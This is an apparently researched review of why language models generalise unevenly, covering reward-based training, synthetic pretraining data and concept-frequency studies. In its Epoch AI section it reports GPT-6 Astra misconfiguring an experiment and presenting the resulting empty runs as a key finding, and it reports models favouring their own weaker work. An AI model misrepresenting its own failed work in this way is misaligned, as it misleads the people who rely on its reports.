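One study tested whether models can apply a familiar procedure in an unfamiliar form by having six models write simple programs in Brainfuck and Befunge, two deliberately awkward programming languages. The prompts contained the full rules of each language and worked examples. Average accuracy was 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. With ten examples, most models could print two-letter words in Befunge, but none got above 2% on programs for factorials or Fibonacci numbers, which are standard exercises in ordinary languages. OpenAI's o1, which had been through extensive reinforcement learning, did by far the best in Brainfuck, but it printed two-letter words correctly only 65.5% of the time and sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time.

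All six models date from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. The test also has the same problem as sums with longer numbers, because a model may have learned to sort a list but fail to keep track of long strings of symbols in a language it has hardly seen.

The proposed remedy is to start reinforcement learning much earlier. A model would first learn to reason by earning rewards on artificial tasks with a small vocabulary, before moving on to natural language. The precedent is Google DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by reinforcement learning, and AlphaZero, which used no human games, surpassed it.

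AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo in other ways too, so Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a small 9 × 9 board. A program trained only by reward won every game against one trained only to imitate top human players. They also tested programs that first imitated people and then learned by reward, with a penalty for straying from the imitated play. Developers often use such a penalty when they train language models. The reward-only program won 66% of games against these programs when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was stricter. Han and colleagues accept that with no penalty and unlimited training, both kinds of program could end up playing equally well.

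They then trained a small language model, Qwen 1.5B, to pick out which of several vectors was at right angles to a given one.

| Training given to Qwen 1.5B | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond its original training | 88% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 94% | 93% |
| Correct answers first, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 80% |

The model that first studied bare answers learned to answer without writing out any steps, so reinforcement learning had no steps to strengthen. This is good evidence that training on bare answers can damage generalisation. It is much weaker evidence against pretraining, because the model that generalised best had also started from ordinary next-token prediction. The success of o1 supports the use of rewards, but it also suggests that reinforcement learning after pretraining can repair some of the damage.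 Han and colleagues acknowledge that reward-based pretraining may take too much compute at scale, and that skills learned on narrow artificial tasks may not transfer to language.

### A kind of inference that models may lack

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind accepts that language models are good at finding patterns in data (induction) and increasingly good at working out what follows from given premises (deduction). But he argues that they can't invent a new explanation for a surprising fact (abduction).

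He uses Einstein's general theory of relativity as a case study against the idea that discovery is compression. When Einstein began the work in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted the observations almost perfectly. One known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learned only by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce. It might also have preferred the extra planet, because curved spacetime makes a theory more complicated before it makes it simpler. Einstein instead started from a thought experiment, in which he realised that acceleration mimics gravity.

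Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions, and could even notice that Newton's physics conflicted with the theory of electromagnetism. But he thinks it couldn't come up with those assumptions itself. He would add simulations of the physical world, in which a system could run its own thought experiments.

One historical case can't show that language models are structurally incapable of anything. The mathematics results of 2026 don't refute him either, since he can count proofs as deduction, though finding a proof may require inventing a new object or idea. His argument also goes beyond the claim of full generalisation, because the principle that acceleration mimics gravity was missing from the physics of 1906. A model could have mastered every concept in that physics and still failed to think of it.

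### Six models at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do, grading them by the standards it applies to staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace, and one attempt at each task with no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the items on Epoch's marking scheme.

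*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

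*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models generally did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. In an example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, despite being given many examples.

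This is strong evidence that abilities remain uneven, but weaker evidence about what the models learned in pretraining. GPT-6 Astra very probably has the concept of a faulty experimental setup and would explain it correctly if asked, but it didn't apply the concept when the task didn't explicitly mention it. If so, either the model failed to generalise to a new task or post-training failed to teach it to check its work. Epoch's scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

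### A shrinking list of failures

People who expect scale to succeed can point out that lists of things models can't do go out of date quickly. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, so Epoch also tested models on its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest setting, compared with about 95% for top human players.

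A result on ARC-AGI-3 also bears directly on Sutskever's argument. The test requires a model to explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% and quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, notes that Astra used an adapter that kept its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison did not. It adds that the ARC Prize team doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence. Astra's efficiency is still notable, because Sutskever's complaint was that models learn inefficiently.

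Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model's skill with robots improved even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes the model turning a tiny keyboard into a games console, apparently without public instructions to follow. He still calls its abilities jagged, but says the gaps are no longer simple errors.

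These cases matter more than the length of the list. Developers can shorten the list by collecting data for each failure, even if models generalise no better, and Ng attributes much of the progress to this kind of work. Gains on tasks that nobody prepared for are harder to explain that way.

Uneven abilities may also reflect where developers put their effort after pretraining. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. If the two companies train on broadly similar web text, the difference probably comes from later choices. The Decoder also cites Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher who thinks reinforcement learning is making models better at code and mathematics while their simple logic and writing quality stagnate or decline. He is only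 about 40% confident in this pessimistic view.

Some failures have also returned or worsened. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, a fault he thought models no longer had. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on benchmarks imply, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026.

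### Telling the explanations apart

New models differ from old ones in so many ways that we can't identify the cause from a list of successes and failures. Better experiments would change one thing at a time.

Researchers could test Sutskever's explanation by inventing a subject, such as a new notation with its own rules, and teaching it to people and models from the same short textbook. If the models needed many more examples, or learned the rules but failed on related problems, missing data could not be the reason. ARC-AGI-3 is already a partial test of this kind, and Astra did very well on it through in-context learning. But models may learn much less efficiently from pretraining text.

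If Ho's explanation is right, models will rarely fail at skills that are well documented in their data, and they will catch up on a neglected skill once someone documents it as thoroughly. If Sutskever is right, the new data will improve that skill but do little for related ones.

To test the objective, researchers would train two models of the same size on the same material with the same amount of compute, and give only one of them rewards from the start. Han and colleagues used Go and a small pretrained model because training a language model from scratch by reward is still very difficult. To test Zahavy's claim, researchers could train a model only on text written before 1907 and see whether it ever proposed that acceleration and gravity are equivalent. If it did, that would refute his claim, but a failure would be harder to interpret because much less text survives from that period.

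Post-training is the easiest of these to vary. A laboratory could post-train copies of one base model, each on a different field, with the same effort. If every field improved quickly, pretraining had probably already taught the underlying concepts. A field that stayed weak despite the effort would be a better candidate for something pretraining had failed to teach.

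## The view that training data should be designed to teach generalisation

When pretraining leaves a model unable to use a concept, its developers can train a larger model on more of the same text, or they can change the text. Some researchers favour changing the text. They think models generalise unevenly from web text largely because nobody wrote it to teach models, and that developers should produce text designed to teach them. Most of this text would be synthetic data, which a model or a program generates.

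### The argument

The case consists of three premises and a conclusion:

1. People write web text for readers who already share much of the background.
2. The text therefore leaves out intermediate steps, the same facts stated in reverse, and the systematic variation that would show which details matter.
3. A model learns the regularities that its data makes useful for prediction. Where the text has these gaps, a shortcut is often as useful as the concept.
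4. So data that supplies what is missing should produce concepts that the model can reuse.

A recipe may say "make a white sauce" without giving the steps, because cooks already know them. A model trained on that recipe could learn where the phrase belongs without learning how to make the sauce. Plenty of other pages explain white sauce, but a rarer technique may have no such page. This matters because a model has to train on hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it, as Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*.

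*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) puts the second premise in mathematical form. It treats the thinking behind a text as a hidden text Z, which comes before the visible text X:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z)

Ordinary pretraining trains the model only on X. The proposal is to infer a plausible Z for each document, write it out, and train the model on both X and Z.

Han and colleagues' example of the sums illustrates the third premise. The conclusion is less secure than any of the premises, because a model that has seen a fact in a thousand wordings may have learned only those wordings and not the fact itself.

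### Where its opponents part from it

Someone who thinks better prediction is enough can accept that web text has gaps but deny that a model can therefore predict it well enough using shortcuts. On this view, a model must learn the concepts to reach a low enough loss, and designed data at most helps it learn them sooner.

Sutskever's explanation is compatible with the premises of this view but undermines its conclusion that training data should be designed to teach generalisation. In his story of two students, the one who practised for 10,000 hours stands for models trained on every existing competition problem and many generated ones. He thinks this designed data produced high scores without good judgement. If models generalise badly because of how they learn, each new dataset will mostly improve the skill it covers.

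Han and colleagues also reject the conclusion, but they blame next-token prediction, which they think ties a model's reasoning to particular ways of expressing things. On this view, writing out more steps would give the model more expressions to imitate. They don't object to design itself, since their own proposal starts by rewarding a model on artificial tasks. Zahavy's doubts about inventing new explanations apply to designed text as much as to web text.

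Ho and Ng both want to fill gaps in the data. But Ho would get the missing data from experts, because a model can't easily generate expert decisions that rarely appear in its training data.

### Four families of designed data

Suppose a web page contains this invented sentence: "Edith Marr built the lighthouse at Carrow Point in 1874, and it went dark in 1921." Developers could turn it into several kinds of training text.

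| Family | Invented sample | What it is meant to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten documents | "The lighthouse at Carrow Point, which shone until 1921, is the work of Edith Marr. She built it in 1874." | The fact, whatever the wording or direction |
| Recombined knowledge | "Marr finished the harbour wall at Senn in 1869 and built the Carrow Point lighthouse five years later." | Links between facts from different documents |
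| Spelled-out inferences | "Could the lighthouse have guided a ship in 1925? It went dark in 1921, and 1925 is later, so it could not." | The steps from known facts to a conclusion |
| Procedural data | "k < p and p < t, so k < t" | The operation, here putting things in order, with no content attached |

Rewriting existing text is the simplest way to make synthetic data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) distinguishes changing a passage's wording and sentence structure from turning it into a task, such as a question and its answer. The generating model only has to rework a given passage, so a small, cheap model can do it, which makes it possible to rewrite a large part of the web.

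Recombined text is meant to capture connections between documents that ordinary pretraining misses. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) gives the example of a paper that introduces a type of neural network and a program that implements it. The program follows from the paper, but a model that reads them as separate documents gets little help in connecting them. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence addressed this in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a set of six open models, with a search engine over its own training data. For each of about 6 million questions, the engine retrieved eight documents, and a model used them to write texts in set forms, such as a legal memorandum, a counterfactual argument or a plan with a fixed budget. This produced 3.18 trillion tokens.

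To spell out inferences, the same team had models write reasoned solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems. It also generated 8.1 million tutoring dialogues between two copies of a model. One copy played a teacher who knew the final answer but was not allowed to reveal it, and the other played a student who had to respond to the teacher's questions. The dialogues were supposed to show a solver finding and correcting errors, but in samples the teacher accepted the student's first attempt roughly 50% to 80% of the time, so many of the dialogues contain no correction.

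Procedural data is the output of a fixed program, such as strings of matching brackets or derivations in logic. Since the strings describe nothing in the world, a model can't predict them by recalling facts, and has to learn the operation that produces them or some shortcut for it. Some researchers use this data for pre-pretraining, a short phase before the model sees any ordinary text. *K2-Horizon* contains similar data. A program took good web pages, appended questions such as how many times the letter g occurs, and computed the exact answers.

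Generated text can also be wrong, and developers disagree about how much this matters. The K2 team did not check most of its mathematics solutions. It argues that a false line such as "2 + 2 = 5" is one bad token among many good ones, and that deleting every flawed solution would make the data less varied. But the French company Pleias reports in *SYNTH* (2025), the announcement of its synthetic corpus, that removing bad reasoning generally improved its models, even though it left less data. The K2 team trained on hundreds of times as much text as Pleias, which may explain part of the difference.

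### TinyStories and the phi models

The idea became prominent in 2023 with TinyStories, a dataset by Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand, and put randomly chosen words in each prompt to keep the stories varied. Models with fewer than 10 million weights learned to write fluent, consistent stories from this data, but only because the stories covered so little of the world. Web-trained models more than ten times as large often became incoherent after a few words.

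Microsoft's phi-1 applied a similar idea to programming later that year. It had 1.3 billion weights and trained on about 6 billion tokens of filtered web data and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, which put it level with models ten times its size. Its successor, phi-1.5, trained mostly on synthetic textbooks. Phi-4, released in 2024, had 14 billion weights, and synthetic data made up about 40% of its training text. It beat GPT-4o on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics.

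Critics complained that the phi models did better on benchmarks than in use. Tramel's *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), a lecture by a researcher at Nvidia, cites a version of this criticism from Pierre-Carl Langlais of Pleias, who thinks that textbook-style data is too narrow and leaves out abilities that users tacitly expect. The complaint is plausible, because many benchmark questions resemble textbook exercises and most user requests don't, so training on textbooks would prepare a model better for benchmarks than for use. Pleias also notes that several standard benchmarks derive from collections of school exercises, though it gives this as a reason to train on such material.

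*It's All Training* (2026), the later paper on SYNTH, blames the reliance on a single template. If every document is a textbook chapter, the corpus has little variety in form, however many subjects it covers. Later phi models included curated web text again. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to compare web text, rewritten text and generated textbooks. As Tramel summarises their results, only the textbooks did harm when they made up a large share of the data.

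Tramel concludes that nobody can list everything a model should know, and that the web already contains the knowledge, including the long tail, but in a poor form. This is a narrower version of the argument, in which developers keep the web's content and redesign its form.

### Which developers use it

Many developers now use synthetic data in pretraining, where they once reserved it for post-training. *It's All Training* lists releases from MiniMax, Moonshot (the developer of Kimi) and Nvidia among those that rely on rewriting. Tramel says Alibaba used trillions of synthetic tokens for Qwen3. Leading laboratories have also begun to build such datasets but don't publish them, so the synthetic share of pretraining data is unknown for models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

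Three developers gave figures for the synthetic share of their training data in 2026. Arcee gave its figures in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), and the K2 team gave its figures in its own report. Poolside, which makes coding models, described its training in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), and Abdin and McHardy (2026) gave the synthetic share in a talk, *The Messy Reality of Scale*.

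| Model | Tokens in pretraining | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | Drawn from a mix for which a contractor generated over 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web text |
| Laguna XS.2 | More than 30 trillion | 13% of the mix |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 22 trillion | About 10 trillion |

These figures show that developers find synthetic text useful, but not that it teaches reusable concepts. Poolside used more of it because strict filtering of the data for Laguna M.1 had made the model see the best documents too many times, and rewriting them gave the next model fresh text. Abdin, who had earlier worked on phi-4, also says that ordinary text leaves reasoning and planning implicit and that synthetic data can make them explicit. She regards synthetic data as a complement to human writing, at least for now.

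The K2 team's choice of training mix suggests that web text becomes more valuable as models grow. The team compared a mix with 36.8% web text to one with 23.0%, which had more mathematics and instruction data. In models with 1.5 billion weights, the mix with less web text averaged higher across 13 benchmarks, at 40.5 to 36.6. But the team used formulas to predict that the web-heavy mix would win by 57.4 to 55.1 in a model with 31.2 billion weights. It followed that prediction, so nobody knows how the other mix would have done at full size. The "web" share also includes rewritten pages and questions generated from them, so this is not a comparison of human writing with synthetic text.

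### Training on nothing but SYNTH

Pleias trained models only on synthetic data. Its SYNTH corpus starts from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, most of them from a list of 50,000 that Wikipedia's editors consider vital. Pleias split these into short passages and generated about a hundred questions from each. To vary the questions, it randomly chose constraints on their type, difficulty, language and style, and on the imagined person asking.

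A second model received each question with its source passage and a related passage, and wrote an answer with reasoning that proceeded as if the answer were not yet known. About a fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything. Other parts of the corpus cover arithmetic, editing, creative writing and answering from supplied sources. The full corpus has almost 80 billion tokens.

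The models range from Monad, with 56 million weights, to a model with 13 billion weights that uses about 1 billion of them for each token. None of them had separate instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. A version of Baguettotron with about 600 million weights was trained on 158 billion tokens, or about two passes through the corpus. It came within 4.7 percentage points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones, though Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. It did much worse on tests that depend on broad knowledge of the web.

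To check that the data was responsible, Pleias trained two more models of the same design with the same amount of compute. One used English Wikipedia, repeated about 17 times, and the other educational PDFs. Neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers, so Pleias gave both some post-training. The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones.

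SYNTH's facts come mostly from Wikipedia, so the comparison with Wikipedia shows that presentation matters. But Pleias built its generators on Google's Gemma 3 and tuned them on the output of a leading model, so SYNTH also passes on skills that other models had learned from far more text. The SYNTH model had also practised answering questions throughout training, while the other two did so only briefly at the end. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the lead came from supplying missing steps and variation.

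Another test better isolates the effect of the missing steps. Pleias retrained the 600-million-weight model on the same questions and answers without the written reasoning. Multiple-choice accuracy and recall of facts hardly changed, but accuracy on open-ended tests fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, with drops of about 10 points on a test of nuclear science and 9 on one of truthfulness. So the written reasoning helped, but only on some tasks. Yet Pleias' *Baguettotron*, the model card for a smaller version, warns that switching off the reasoning in the finished model hurts its recall of facts. It seems a model can come to depend on a format that it didn't need for learning the facts.

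SYNTH's models learned little beyond what Pleias put in their training data. When asked about 600 Wikipedia subjects outside the source articles, the largest model declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects inside them. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable statements were correct, compared with 82% for subjects inside the source articles. A web-trained model that uses about as many weights per token declined only 7% of the time, and 81% of its checkable statements were correct. Declining is useful when a model would otherwise answer wrongly, and no model can be expected to learn facts missing from its training data. But skills were missing too, and Baguettotron could not call software tools until Pleias generated examples of tool calls.

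Pleias says that fully synthetic training won't yet produce a "gpt-5 at home", and lists mixing SYNTH with web text as future work. An outside team has already used the two in sequence. *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a small model trained first on about 350 billion tokens of educational web text, for broad knowledge, and then on about 250 billion tokens from SYNTH, to learn to reason with that knowledge.

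## How often a concept must appear before a model learns it

If a model can learn a concept from a handful of examples, training on more web text should soon teach it most rare concepts, but if it needs thousands, it will fail to learn many of them even while its average loss keeps falling. Researchers have studied this by counting how often each concept appears in the training data and testing how well models handle it. One of the broadest of these studies covered images and captions, and an earlier one covered facts in text.

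### Counting concepts in captioned images

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied two kinds of model that learn from captioned images on the web. Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, produce a picture from a description. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, and can then classify photographs by comparing each one with the names of the categories. People often call this ability "zero-shot" because CLIP isn't trained specifically on the categories in the test. But those categories may appear many times in its pretraining data, so Udandarao and colleagues counted how often they did.

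The researchers took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests. Most were things, such as "goldfish" or "abbey", and some were activities, such as "brushing teeth". For each concept, they searched the captions and ran an image-tagging program over the pictures, then counted only the picture-caption pairs in which both matched the concept. Captions alone would have been unreliable, because in the five datasets they searched, between 5% and 36% of pairs had no concept in common between the picture and its caption.

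They then tested 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. Average performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

The values of a and b depend on the model and the test. Suppose a model correctly identifies 20% of photographs of concepts that appear 100 times in its data, and 30% for concepts that appear 1,000 times. The formula predicts 40% at 10,000 appearances and 50% at 100,000. Every tenfold increase in appearances adds 10 percentage points, so going from 20% to 30% takes 900 more images of a concept, while going from 40% to 50% takes 90,000 more. The formula describes averages over groups of concepts with similar frequencies, and accuracy on a single concept can be far from the prediction.

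Common concepts are also more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, which could explain the result even if frequency had no effect. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues looked at a model trained on a dataset of 200 million images from which the 50 million most similar to the test images had been removed. The model did much worse overall, but its accuracy still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency. Accuracy followed the same pattern in models trained on 30 million synthetic images and captions, in which the mix of concepts was deliberately different from the web's.

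They also built Let It Wag!, a test made up of 130,000 photographs of 290 rare concepts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Half of the concepts appear fewer than 100 times in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, by as much as 20 points. A small model scored 20.1% on ImageNet and 3.7% on Let It Wag!, while one of the strongest scored 83.4% and 71.9%. Among high-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on Let It Wag!, so the gap narrowed as models improved. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026).

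More data also narrows the gap. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that an uneven mix of concepts harms CLIP less than it harms ordinary image classifiers, and that the harm shrinks as the dataset grows. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 100 billion examples. At that scale, scores on many common, Western-centred tests had almost stopped rising, but the models were still improving on culturally diverse concepts and on languages with little data.

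In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) asked how many training images of a person or an art style Stable Diffusion needs before it can imitate that person or style recognisably. They ranked hundreds of people and styles by their number of training images and looked for the point at which the imitations became markedly better. That point was between 200 and 600 images, depending on the model and the subject.

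### Rare facts in language models

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in text. They took questions from two collections of trivia and search queries and counted the training documents relevant to each. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a relevant document was one that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly with 10 relevant documents and more than 55% with 10,000, an average gain of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

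The counts are more reliable when the corpus is fully public. *NanoKnow* (2026) matched questions to the training data of nanochat, a small open model. The model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five.

BLOOM's performance on rare facts improved only slowly as the model got larger. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and found that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people. That is over five million times its actual size, so making BLOOM bigger was an impractical way to teach it rare facts, although the figure is too far beyond the data to be a forecast.

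Collecting another web corpus would not have helped much either, because a fact that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their counts of relevant documents. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between concept frequencies in different image datasets.

### The models of 2025 and 2026

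BLOOM dates from 2022, and current models have learned far more. For most of them, outsiders can't count how often a concept appears in the training data, so they have to estimate it from public sources. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested 32 models on obscure questions, warns that such results are therefore only associations.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and relevant. They used the number of published works on a topic as a substitute for its frequency in training data. For 16 models of known size, one formula explained about 60% of the variation in scores:

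quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Near the middle of the curve, multiplying the number of works by ten adds about 0.12 to the score, and multiplying the number of weights by ten adds about 0.37. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 correctly recalled had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-weight version and 806 for the 405-billion-weight version.

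The largest model of known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek, to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. But this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of rarity. Ten good references would be almost a third of the works on rural school dropout, while on climate change the model could choose the ten most famous papers from more than a million. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek's scores were almost uncorrelated with frequency, because it did well on nearly all of them.

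*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions, sorted into seven tiers by obscurity. Among open models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights. The best models answered only 22% to 28% of the most obscure tier correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. However, that tier was bound to be difficult because Li filled it with questions that a leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had got wrong.

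Li also tested whether newer models answer more factual questions correctly than older ones of the same size. Newer models clearly score higher on reasoning tests, and by one estimate the number of weights needed for a given score halves every three and a half months. If factual knowledge had followed that trend, accuracy on Li's questions would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers have fitted more reasoning ability into a given number of weights, but apparently not more rare facts. This would be expected if rules such as addition can be compressed but facts such as the name of a village's mayor cannot.

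A model that fails a question about a rare fact may have seen the fact often enough to store it, but not often enough to recall it easily. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts a model never stored from facts it stored but fails to recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in its benchmark, and the recall failures were disproportionately for rare facts. Letting the models reason before answering recovered a substantial share of the facts they had otherwise failed to recall.

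### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation of why progress into the tail is so slow. They suppose that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum could be a fact, a procedure or some other basic skill, and a model either has it or doesn't. Models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and the frequencies follow a power law. If p_k is the share of predictions that need the k-th most common skill, then

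p_k ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

where α is a positive number. Suppose also that a model needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. In a corpus with D examples, skill k appears about D × p_k times, so the last skill the model learns is the one for which D × p_k = τ. Solving for k gives the number of skills learned:

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1))

If α is 1, frequency is proportional to 1/k², and the number of skills grows with the square root of the data. Ten times the data therefore teaches √10, or about 3.2, times as many skills. Here is how that works out if there are 10,000 skills, each of which takes 100 examples to learn:

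| Examples in the data | Skills learned | Share of all skills | Predictions that need a skill the model lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 77 | 0.8% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 246 | 2.5% | 0.24% |
| 100 million | 779 | 7.8% | 0.07% |

Learning all 10,000 skills would take about 16 billion examples. In the original model, the list of skills is infinite, so some always remain unlearned, though they matter less and less.

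The last two columns show that a model can have a low average loss and still lack most skills. With 100 million examples, fewer than one prediction in a thousand requires a skill the model lacks, so its loss is very close to the floor, yet it has learned less than 8% of the skills. The model is still far from full generalisation, although Pachocki could reply, correctly for most purposes, that the other 9,221 skills hardly matter.

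Real text seems to have a flatter distribution than this. Michaud and colleagues measured how quickly loss fell with model size in Pythia, a family of open language models, and their result implies an α of about 0.083. If that is right, training on ten times the data would teach a model roughly eight times as many skills, but would remove only about 16% of the loss that training could still remove. Many of the new skills would be rare, and the model would still have a great many left to learn.

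Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks of unequal frequency. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string was odd or even. The network learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the sudden improvements averaged out into a smooth fall in loss. The evidence from language is weaker. As the Pythia models increased in size, loss fell suddenly on some tokens but gradually on most. Michaud and colleagues suggest the fall was gradual because predicting most tokens takes several skills, but they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

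The order in which a model learns skills may also depend on more than their frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews later work in which some skills are prerequisites for others, and language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model as an alternative, and finds that its predictions of how loss falls with scale seem closer to published results. If rare skills build on common ones, a model might need fewer examples of each rare skill than assumed in the simple calculation.

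### Competition for limited capacity

The calculation above assumes that the obstacle is too few examples. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found cases in which thousands of examples were not enough. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. They trained Pythia models on the mixtures and asked them to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

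Models with 410 million weights learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people when biographies made up 30% or less of the training text. At 40%, they got about 80% of the details right. When the share of biographies was fixed, small models scored close to zero, but accuracy quickly rose above 60% beyond a certain model size. Longer training hardly helped below these thresholds. With biographies at 20% of the text, a model with 70 million weights was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none.

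Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model has limited capacity, and training tends to fill it with whatever lowers the loss most for the capacity used. Suppose a fact takes 10 bits to store, and knowing it lowers the total loss by 10 bits per million tokens of training text. If a pattern in web text also takes 10 bits to store but lowers the loss by 20 bits per million tokens, the model should learn the pattern first. Repeating the whole mixture doesn't change this, because the fact and the pattern appear more often by the same factor.

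A larger model has room for the most valuable patterns and can spend what is left on facts. The invented biographies were all equally common, so they all became worth storing at about the same point, which is why accuracy jumped. The theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls with its size M:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

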